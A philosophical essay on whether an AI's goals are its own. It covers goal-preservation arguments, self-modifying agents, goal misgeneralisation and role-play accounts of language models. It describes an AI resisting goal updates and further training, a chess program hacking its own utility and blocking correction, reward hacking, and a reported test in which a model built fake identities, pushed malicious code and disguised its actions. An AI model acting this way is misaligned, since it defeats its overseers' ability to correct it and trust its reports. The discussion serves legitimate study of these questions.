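To decide that learning isn't worth the electricity, the robot would need a way to evaluate the standard it uses to judge everything else. People seem able to do this. For example, a botanist might give up research to look after a sick parent, or a man might spend thirty years getting rich and then decide he never had any use for the money. Philosophers disagree about what such people are doing, and according to a well-known argument in AI, a fully rational machine would never do it.

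### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of self-government in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People want things, such as a drug, but they also want to have or lack certain desires. Frankfurt called these wants second-order desires. A second-order volition is a more specific kind: wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving so as to understand it, without wanting to act on it.

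Frankfurt compared three addicts. The first hates his craving and wants his desire to stay clean to prevail, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a craving he doesn't identify with. The second is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third doesn't care which of his desires he acts on and follows the strongest. Frankfurt called someone like this a wanton, and thought all animals and very young children are wantons too.

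The greenhouse robot is also a wanton. An engineer could give it a second function that ranks goals as the first ranks harvests, perhaps favouring goals that keep more species alive. The robot could then stop growing tomatoes and start keeping bees. But as the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975, second-order desires are only more desires. If the tomato goal isn't the robot's own because the robot merely finds itself with it, the same is true of the ranking, and a third level would only postpone the problem. Frankfurt answered that the series ends when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly and has no wish to reconsider. People often do stop there, but a robot might have no doubts only because nobody built it to have them.

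### Principles an agent can endorse

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives a stricter account of autonomy. Someone who wants to be rich has a reason to save, but only because they happen to want money. Kant thought a will that takes its principles from such wants is governed from outside, even though the wants are the person's own. Someone with an autonomous will acts on principles they could want every rational agent to follow.

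Christine Korsgaard developed this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A person who wants a sausage, unlike a dog, can ask whether wanting it is a reason to take it. Answering requires a principle, and Korsgaard held that people find their principles in their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, teacher or friend. People can give up most of these identities, but Korsgaard argued that anyone who values any of them must also value the capacity for reflection on which they all depend, in themselves and in everyone else.

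On Frankfurt's account, the robot's goal would be its own only if the robot wanted its desire for tomatoes to guide it. On Korsgaard's Kantian account, the robot would have to ask whether a heavier harvest is a reason to do anything. It might answer that people need to eat and carry on growing tomatoes, and the goal would then be its own even though the owner supplied it. Korsgaard's account therefore requires that an agent be able to reject a goal, but not that it actually reject it. Frankfurt doesn't require even that ability. His willing addict couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt still counts the craving as the addict's own because he wants it to move him.

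### The argument that a rational agent protects its goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to keep the goal from changing.

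Suppose the greenhouse robot has ten seasons left and expects to harvest 5,000 kilograms of tomatoes in each. Someone offers it an update that would replace its tomato goal with the goal of growing as many orchids as possible.

| Choice | Tomatoes over ten seasons | Orchids over ten seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the update | 50,000 kg | 0 |
| Accept the update | 0 kg | 20,000 |

The robot has to decide on the update while it still values only tomatoes. It compares 50,000 tomatoes with none and refuses, and it would still refuse if it could grow a million orchids. If someone installed the update anyway, the robot would refuse to change back, because it would then value only orchids. The argument supports keeping whichever final goal an agent already has, so it gives no reason to think that tomatoes are better than orchids.

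There are exceptions. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Suppose the greenhouse robot's owner offers it a mixed goal that would leave a fifth of the beds for tomatoes, yielding 10,000 kilograms over ten seasons, and may scrap the robot if it refuses. If the probability of scrapping is *p*, refusing has an expected yield of (1 − *p*) × 50,000 kilograms, so the robot should accept if *p* is greater than 0.8.

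Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to trade, or might discard part of a complicated utility function that took too much space to store. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves its old ones. Bostrom's most interesting exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. This agent could give up its other goals even if doing so didn't serve them, although its goal of becoming compassionate would still be fixed.

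The argument is also a problem for Frankfurt's account. A robot that resists the orchid update wants its desire for tomatoes to keep guiding it, which looks like a second-order volition. But it wants this only because the desire leads to tomatoes. The robot is judging its goal by that same goal, which is hardly the independent judgment the account was meant to capture.

How often an agent has reason to protect its goal depends on the choices it faces. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. The agent serves its present goal best by changing it, because the changed agent will press the right button and so go back to wanting to press the left one.

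Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In one example, the agent can keep its desires and later choose freely between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose *a*. It may care whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes to consider: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If it values each outcome independently and at random from the same continuous range, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it will keep its desires two times out of three. This bias towards keeping its desires is much weaker than the greenhouse example suggests, and it arises partly because keeping them leaves more options open.

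### Agents that would rewrite their own utility functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function that it will have at the next step. It can leave the function alone or replace it with any other. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways in which an agent might value an action:

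$$Q^{\mathrm{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\Big]\qquad Q^{\mathrm{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]\qquad Q^{\mathrm{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Big]$$

- *t* is the present step, and *k* runs over this step and all later ones.
- *u* is a utility function that scores each step from 0 to 1. With the subscript *t* it is the agent's present function, and with *k* + 1 it is the one that the agent will have after step *k*.
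- γ reduces the weight of later steps, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning.
- 𝔼 is the average over what the agent expects. With "re", the agent takes into account that changing itself will change what it does later. With "ig", it assumes that it will carry out its present plan whatever it does to itself.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by the goals it will have by then. Their ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their present goals, but only the realistic agent foresees the effect of changing itself.

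Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a perfect score of 1 in every season adds up to 10. The greenhouse robot expects to grow 80 per cent of the greatest possible tomato harvest each season. If it grew orchids instead, it could reach 95 per cent of the greatest possible number. It could also give itself a utility function that scores 1 whatever happens, but then it would have no reason to grow anything and might let the plants die. A change made now affects what the robot does from next season.

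| What the robot does to its goal | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the tomato goal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Changes to orchids | 9.5 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Makes every outcome score 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

The hedonistic robot gives itself a goal that is always satisfied. Everitt and colleagues proved that this choice is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently. The program then only needs to stop people from changing it back. The ignorant robot gives all three options the same value, so it may damage its own goal by accident. The realistic robot keeps its goal because it takes into account that changing it would lose nine-tenths of the tomatoes it expects. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, it will never change itself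 in a way that makes its actions worse by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

The proof depends on several assumptions.

- The agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do.
- It begins with a perfectly optimal policy, so it has no limits of time or computing power.
- Its beliefs about the world, and the scores it gives to events, do not depend on whether it has changed itself.
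- Nobody else alters its utility function.

The model also lets the agent make any change at any moment. Everitt and colleagues point out that this exaggerates what real agents could do, but it makes the result stronger, since an agent that keeps its goal when it could change anything would also keep it when it had fewer options. The result doesn't cover agents that cheat by manipulating what they observe. A realistic chess program would keep its goal of winning rewards, but might still hack the chessboard software to report victories.

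Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal, because they define a realistic agent as one that uses that goal to choose its actions. The theorem therefore shows what follows if an agent judges the future by its present goal, but not that a rational agent has to do so.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. But according to Southan and colleagues, an agent does not violate means-rationality by giving up a goal. Before the change, it has not yet failed to take the means to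 that goal, and afterwards any failure concerns a goal it no longer has.

Their argument has some support in the theory of rationality. Suppose someone intends to catch the early train, believes this requires setting an alarm, but doesn't intend to set one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, one view is that she can restore consistency by setting the alarm, by giving up her plan to catch the train, or by ceasing to believe that she needs an alarm. If consistency is all that means-rationality demands, giving up the plan satisfies it as well as setting the alarm does.

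In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gave the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her decision will prevent one. Another commenter pointed out that the dispute depends on whether an agent judges the future by its current values or its future ones, which is also the difference between Everitt and colleagues' realistic and hedonistic agents. Southan answered that the paper doesn't assume an agent that seeks maximum satisfaction, and that its point is only that giving up a goal doesn't leave the agent with an unsatisfied goal.

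Each side seems right about a different kind of goal. Someone who plans to go swimming on Saturday usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it by then, so she loses nothing if she loses interest. A father who wants his daughter to be safe next year wants this whether or not he will still care next year, and would be horrified by a pill that made him indifferent. A machine could have either kind of goal. The robot's goal is like the father's if its utility function counts tomatoes in every future season. If it counts tomatoes only while the robot still has the tomato goal, the robot loses nothing by changing that goal.

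Southan also points out that people may have another reason to keep their goals, since giving one up can make their lives worse. An AI without well-being would have no such reason. A machine with needs of its own might have one, but it might equally have a reason to drop a goal if pursuing it wore out the machine's parts.

### Totschnig's case for revising goals

Totschnig calls Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning "the finality argument". Its supporters say people sometimes reorient their lives because evolution and society have left them with a jumble of competing impulses and no truly final goal. Engineers, they argue, can give a machine a clear one. Totschnig grants that some people probably have no final goal, but rejects the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

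Totschnig's first reason is that an agent can only understand a goal in terms of what it knows. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left to clip and nobody is left to clip it. If the AI concludes that it doesn't, it will stop long before it has converted the whole universe. Petersen thought an exact technical description might avoid the problem. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories too. The definition of the metre relies on light, vacuum and the second, and nobody today could carry out a goal that mentioned phlogiston without first deciding how to interpret the word.

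For much of the twentieth century, many botanists put tomatoes in their own genus, *Lycopersicon*, but botanists now usually class them with potatoes in *Solanum*. A robot with the goal of maximising its yield of *Lycopersicon* would have to decide whether this change made its goal meaningless, left it as it was, or extended it to potatoes. The robot couldn't decide by asking which interpretation serves its present goal, because its present goal is different under each interpretation.

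This is a serious gap in the finality argument, but it is less clearly an example of autonomy. Totschnig holds that an agent that reinterprets its goal in this way is deciding for itself what its goal will be. But a robot might start growing potatoes without ever asking whether yield of any kind was worth pursuing, in which case neither the robot nor anyone else would have chosen the new goal.

Totschnig's other argument deals with that question directly.

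1. A general AI would understand the world, including its own construction and history.
2. It would therefore understand what goals are. In particular, it would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it.
3. It would see a goal that its makers had installed as irrelevant unless it recognised a value behind it.
4. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it, and would change its original goal if that goal did not.

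In an earlier paper, Totschnig considered whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution, or an agent's own will. Totschnig concluded that on each view, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it found values in that source.

The weak point in Totschnig's argument is the step from understanding to motivation. An anthropologist can understand why a community forbids a certain food and still eat it. Similarly, a robot could know what people mean by a valid goal, know that its own goal came from a tomato grower's business plan, and go on growing tomatoes. Bostrom appeals to David Hume, who thought that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom adds that even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan superbly without being able to grasp them. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction,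 planning and choosing means to ends, while Totschnig also includes an understanding of what makes goals worth having, so they are partly discussing different abilities.

There is a further difficulty if values come from an agent's own will, because the robot, whose will is already set on tomatoes, would seem to need no other justification for valuing them.

Totschnig accuses the other side of imagining future AI on the model of today's programs. Segerdahl (2022) suspects that everyone in the debate projects human self-images onto future AI, and that they disagree only about which image to project. Totschnig's argument seems open to this charge. It shows that a machine that understood goals as reflective people do might revise its own, but not that every general intelligence would understand goals that way.

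### Dennis's reply

The computer scientist Louise Dennis accepts part of Totschnig's conclusion for more practical reasons. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), she points out that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so any real agent's actions will sometimes have effects it didn't foresee, including on its own utility function. Real agents also have limited time and memory, and they may settle for an action that looks good enough or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. An agent that uses such shortcuts may even change its utility function deliberately.

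Many AI programs don't maximise anything. In planning research, a goal is usually a state that the program either reaches or doesn't, such as "enough paper clips". A greenhouse robot whose goal was to fill 200 crates would have no reason to resist an orchid update once it had filled them.

These points make a change of goals more likely, but not always more autonomous. If the robot installs a faulty update and restarts devoted to orchids, its goal has changed in the way a person's personality changes after a blow to the head. Shortcuts in reasoning could also let an agent drop a goal without any better reason for doing so.

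Dennis also denies that full autonomy requires an agent to change its final goal. A program might have a hierarchy of utility functions, with "serve humanity" at the top and "make paper clips" below it. When the world had enough paper clips, the top function would select something else to make. Totschnig would presumably say that such a program isn't fully autonomous, because the top function never changes. Dennis doubts this, since the program would take up and drop lower goals so flexibly that many people would call it fully autonomous.

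How convincing this is depends on how much the top function leaves open. A robot whose top function is "maximise tomatoes" has hardly anything to decide except methods, while one whose top function is "do what is worthwhile" has to work out nearly everything that matters, including whether to grow tomatoes at all. A person who could never stop caring about justice would still spend a lifetime deciding what justice requires, and it would be odd to say they did not govern themselves. Frankfurt's willing addict also supports Dennis, because the addict's desire is his own even though he cannot give it up.

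Dennis considers values expressed as symbolic rules instead of scores. Researchers have designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that can veto a target under the laws of war, and a robot architecture in which ethical reasoning can make the planner consider new options. Existing systems use such rules to limit how a program pursues its goal, but Dennis sees no reason in principle why rules couldn't also select goals. If people could specify the values accurately and make them permanent, the system might be both fully autonomous and friendly.

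### Whether autonomy would make a machine ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, go further and argue that a truly autonomous machine couldn't act unethically, even if nobody had installed any values in it. They think AI researchers have confused autonomy with independence. A child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 because that is his own choice hasn't understood what it means to think for himself. In their view, someone who claims the right to harm innocent people for the same reason makes a similar mistake.

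Hooker and Kim start from the idea that behaviour counts as autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it. A mosquito bite has a chemical explanation but no reasons behind it. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and they are coherent only if they would justify the same action for anyone in the same position. Hooker and Kim derive a generalisation principle from this, which requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting the same way.

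Suppose the greenhouse robot lies to buyers about its use of pesticides because lying is convenient. If every seller lied whenever it was convenient, buyers would believe nobody and the lie would achieve nothing, so the robot's reason is self-defeating and fails the test. Employees who lied to the Nazi police to protect Anne Frank's family pass the test, because they lied to avoid revealing where the family was hiding, and this would have worked even if the police had believed nobody.

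The reason tested must be the agent's real reason, stated as generally as it applies. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on non-emergency trips, under a separate rule for each route and time of day. Each rule passes the test because it applies too rarely to affect other drivers. But the ambulance's real reason is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would ignore sirens.

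A second principle forbids interfering with other agents' plans. Hooker and Kim argue that if I override your plans for some reason, I must accept that you could override mine for the same reason, and I would then be deciding not to do what I have decided to do. They allow some interference. For example, a robot may pull you out of the way of a car you haven't noticed, because your plan was to cross only if no car was coming.

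The objection is that a machine can be consistent and care about nobody. Suppose the robot poisons a neighbour's cats because they dig up its seedlings. If every grower with the same reason did this, the seedlings would still be safe, so the policy passes the generalisation test. The second principle might protect the neighbour's plans, but it doesn't protect the cats for their own sake, because they have no plans of the required kind. Hooker and Kim state that an autonomous machine wouldn't need sympathy. But a machine that followed only these two principles, without sympathy or some other concern for animals, wouldn't treat a cat's suffering as a reason to stop.

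The argument for the second principle is also doubtful. A chess player who tries to checkmate you accepts that you have an equally good reason to checkmate her, but she doesn't decide to lose. Recognising that others have a reason to stop you is different from planning to be stopped, so a ruthless agent could admit that others had just as much reason to interfere with it and still pursue its goals. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar problem for Korsgaard with the example of an idealised Mafioso, who reflects on his code of strength and honour and endorses it.

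Hooker and Kim could reply that such agents have not reasoned fully. But reasoning fully would then have to involve more than being consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that if rationality is only taking suitable means to one's ends, morality appears to lose its rational authority. Someone whose ends don't include other people's welfare could then ignore morality without making a mistake.

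Even if the argument succeeded, it would give limited protection. Hooker and Kim classify incoherent behaviour as mere behaviour, not autonomous action, but a machine that poisoned people would be just as dangerous if it weren't acting autonomously. Their practical proposal is more useful: machines should be able to state the real reason for everything they do, so that people can test that reason.

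### Which agents the argument covers

The goal-preservation argument holds best for an agent that has an explicit utility function, scores the whole future by it, and foresees how changing the function would alter its own behaviour. Such an agent, called realistic, will accept a new final goal only when adopting it serves the old one. This conclusion depends little on how intelligent the agent is in other ways. A brilliant realistic agent would protect even a silly goal, while an equally brilliant hedonistic agent, which scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, would trade an excellent goal for one that is always satisfied.

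If a goal is vague, the argument covers only the cases the goal already settles. A robot devoted to tomatoes will resist becoming devoted to orchids, but its goal doesn't determine whether an inedible fruit counts as a tomato. The robot will have to settle that through later learning, and two identical robots with different experiences could settle it differently.

An agent has more room to change its final goals when they conflict. Suppose the robot cares about both tomatoes and bees but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and a pesticide would save 300 kilograms of fruit but kill a colony. Each goal gives the robot a reason to stop caring about the other. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro discusses a similar case, a machine that has to weigh chess against checkers, and expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express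 them in a single utility function. Once the robot had done this, the earlier argument would apply to it. But neither goal determines how many kilograms a colony is worth, so by setting the rate the robot would partly decide its final goal.

Whether the argument applies to learned goals depends on what training produces. Engineers who train a neural network don't write its goal into a line of code that it could protect or edit. One commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* observed that few people expect real AI to work like the formal model, and that a goal is more likely to emerge from a complex system as a whole. A trained system might have only a collection of habits that look like a goal in familiar situations, which would give it no definite standard for comparing its future with and without a change. But if training produced a system that cared about particular results,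 planned far ahead and understood that more training could alter what it cared about, that system would have the same reason as the tomato robot to resist.

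## When a trained model's goals count as its own

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights to make behaviour that earned reward more likely. The reward is a number in the training program, and the finished network usually doesn't receive it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine which one the network learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

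### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. It had apparently learned to move right. Further tests supported this explanation over the alternative that it was heading for the wall.

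Goal misgeneralisation is their name for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one that earned reward. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two kinds of explanation for the agent's path, τ:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)\qquad\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

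Here R is a goal the agent might be pursuing, *d* is a "device", or a rule of behaviour with no goal, and η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. The first sum is the probability of the path if some goal explains it, and the second is its probability if a device does. A goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and the first sum is larger than the second on average.

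The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels were flawed. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of them greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure from goal misspecification, in which developers or users specify the wrong goal. Language models can fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the models learned to favor that position instead of the right answer.

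Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a means can become an end. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always worthwhile. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

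*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes goals that are an agent's own subjective desires from goals that are its designer's desires for it. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it headed right. The agent may not have had a single goal, however. Langosco and colleagues found that its actor, which chose the moves, and its critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin.

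### Goals from a history of learning

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit of pressing the right-hand button. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning have goals, while those trained by supervised learning do not.

In supervised learning, the training program supplies the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs don't affect what it receives next. The image classifier AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories this way. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the system which action was correct, and each action affects the next situation. The system has to learn which actions lead to situations where reward is available. One common method changes the estimated value of an action in proportion to an error:

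$$\delta = R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

- Q(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*.
- R is the immediate reward.
- Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation.
- γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the greenhouse robot can run its fans, which earns nothing, and then shake the dry flowers, which sets fruit and earns 10. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. On the first day, running the fans produces no error, because the estimate for shaking the flowers is still zero. Shaking the flowers produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second day, running the fans produces an error of 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The robot now has a reason to run the fans, because doing so leads to an action that earns reward.

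Butlin's test of agency is whether a system is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it produces some of its outputs selectively because it has learned what they contribute to later results. Butlin draws on a theory of biological function, on which a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Learning from feedback also preserves things because of their effects. Butlin holds that when it preserves whole sequences of actions because they lead to more reward, the system as a whole has a goal.

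On this view, a program that plans routes on a map its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A trained network is still an agent after engineers freeze it. The most doubtful consequence is that a mimic would not count as an agent. If an engineer used supervised learning to train a second greenhouse robot to copy the first one's every move, Butlin would say that only the first was an agent, because only its training was sensitive to what the moves achieved. But both robots would do the same thing in a heatwave. The difference in their training helps explain why they behave as they do, but it is less clear that it determines which of them is pursuing a goal now.

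In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. A later paper, *The agency in language agents*, is more favourable to counting language models as agents. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin considers a basic chatbot a borderline case, accepts with qualifications that chatbots refined by reinforcement learning are agents, and considers language model agents that evaluate their own attempts clear cases of agency.

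But Butlin thinks a system can have a goal without having a desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition guides his behaviour but gives him no reason to turn on a radio. Butlin thinks that desires must figure in practical reasoning, and that an agent must acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make them cohere. In one experiment, 25 language model agents lived in a simulated town, and their designers gave one of them the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents reflected on their memories but not on their goals, so Butlin does not credit them with desires.

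### A profile of one language model agent

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the yes-or-no test with a profile on five dimensions. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes an incident that shows how the profile works. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, while pursuing its assigned goal in a cybersecurity test, researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the model, it altered its earlier activity to appear harmless.

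| Dimension | What it involves | Mythos 5 in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and, at a high level, calculating which action has the best expected outcome | Clearly present at the basic level, though the incident alone doesn't show whether it compared expected outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starting activity without a prompt and, at a high level, learning and developing goals that the designer did not intentionally supply | Someone else set the task, but it developed new subgoals |
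| Efficacy | Affecting the world without other people's help | Partial, since it acted through a computer and needed a maintainer's approval |
| Planning | Choosing present actions for their later usefulness, over longer or shorter periods | Well developed, since the identities were useful only for a later step |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to examine one's reasons and endorse or reject them | Unclear |

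It is easy to read too much into the entry for autonomy, because Dung uses "goal" in a weak sense, in which a chess program has the goal of capturing its opponent's queen. By that standard, creating a false identity was a new goal, but it served a task that someone else had set. Totschnig would call setting such a goal operational autonomy.

Dung wants the account to be neutral about origins, so that evolution and engineering can both produce agents, but the autonomy dimension still depends partly on origins. A system scores lower on it the more its behaviour depends on what its designer built in, and higher if it develops new preferences over its lifetime, as a cat does. A goal's origin is thus one matter of degree among several in the profile, and a system with a designer's goal can still score highly on planning and intentionality.

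### Choosing without having chosen the goal

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that we find out whether a system chooses by asking what best explains its behaviour. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires control what it does.

The greenhouse robot has control over opening the vent only if it would not open it without intending to dry the air, and would open it in other similar circumstances if it had that intention. A deterministic program can also have alternatives. The exact state of the robot's circuits may permit only one next move, but the description "it believes the air is damp and wants fruit" fits many circuit states, some of which lead it to open the vent and others to use the fans. List thinks the description in terms of beliefs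 and wants is the relevant one for choice.

List's test draws on Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. If this explains the system clearly better than any description without choices, List counts that as evidence that the system really is a choosing agent. A chess computer fails the test because a fixed rule that assigns a move to each position explains it just as well. A system too complex for any such description might pass. The evidence therefore depends partly on how well people can understand the system. If researchers came to understand a language model as fully as they understand a chess program, the case for its free will would weaken even though the model had not changed.

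List doesn't think that waiting for a prompt rules out free will, and he compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal. Another example is a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. Free will in this sense concerns the choices a system makes in pursuing a goal, even if someone else chose the goal, as when somebody assigned the drone its coastline.

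List adds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. An adult human is a conventional case of individual moral agency, and a corporation is a conventional case of non-human, collective legal agency. Fourie considers both moral and legal agency controversial for an individual non-human such as an AI system. Still, the law could treat an AI's contracts, or damage it causes, as the AI's own acts without deciding that it is a moral agent. A corporation already owns property and signs contracts in its own name, although its founders decided its purpose. The law's attribution of an act to an agent is therefore poor evidence that the goal behind the act is the agent's own.

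### Characters who have goals

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. A model that has learned to continue all kinds of text can continue a detective's lines or a murderer's. The model doesn't necessarily share any goals the character has.

A guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why the difference matters. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some questions later, the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. The model had not settled on 7 beforehand, although its answer suggests that it had. This becomes clear if the experimenter removes all randomness until the last answer, so that the model is in exactly the same state in every run, and then lets chance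 affect that answer. Different runs can then produce different numbers, which means none of them had settled on one earlier. Only the character the model was playing had a secret number, since the model itself just had a tendency to supply one when asked.

If a greenhouse owner's prompt tells a model "you have always loved bees", the model can immediately write convincingly about years of devotion to them. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person reading from a misleading script, and argues that giving a character an objective in a prompt does not by itself make it the model's objective. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to play an investment manager under pressure, and it traded on inside information and concealed this from its manager. Shkolnikov points out that the researchers supplied both the role and the objective.

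The role-play account is a strong objection to inferring a model's own goals from a single conversation, but a weaker one to attributing to it goals that persist whatever the prompt. Developers train a chatbot to play much the same assistant in nearly every conversation, so that character's aims depend on the model's weights as well as on the user's prompt. An actor playing Macbeth has aims of his own besides Macbeth's, but the role-play account doesn't require the model to have any aims besides the character's. If the same character appears across conversations and the model has no other aims, the character's goals are the best candidates for the system's own.

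Even if a trained model's goals counted as its own, we would still need to say which thing has them. In a paper summarised on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Butlin and others address this by asking which of the entities associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. Their strongest candidates include a running instance of the model and two versions of the idea that the mind is a persona. So whatever has a goal might last for one conversation or for as long as the developer keeps the model in use.

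### The objection from origin

Even a stable goal that guides the whole system may seem borrowed. The objection runs as follows.

1. A goal is not an agent's own if someone else gave it to the agent to serve their own purposes.
2. Developers choose a model's training data and rewards so that its goals will serve their purposes.
3. Therefore a trained model's goals are not its own.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, express a similar thought when they say that it isn't up to a Mars rover whether or how it explores.

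The CoinRun agent is a difficult case for the second premise because nobody intended it to run past the coin. But a goal that nobody intended isn't automatically the agent's own. If it were, careless training would produce more autonomous machines than careful training.

The usual reply is that people's goals also come from outside, through genes and upbringing. Butlin (2023) says in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience is that humans and other animals are reinforcement learners, so even the mechanism may be similar. List argues that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that formed one's character, and that courts never ask for such control.

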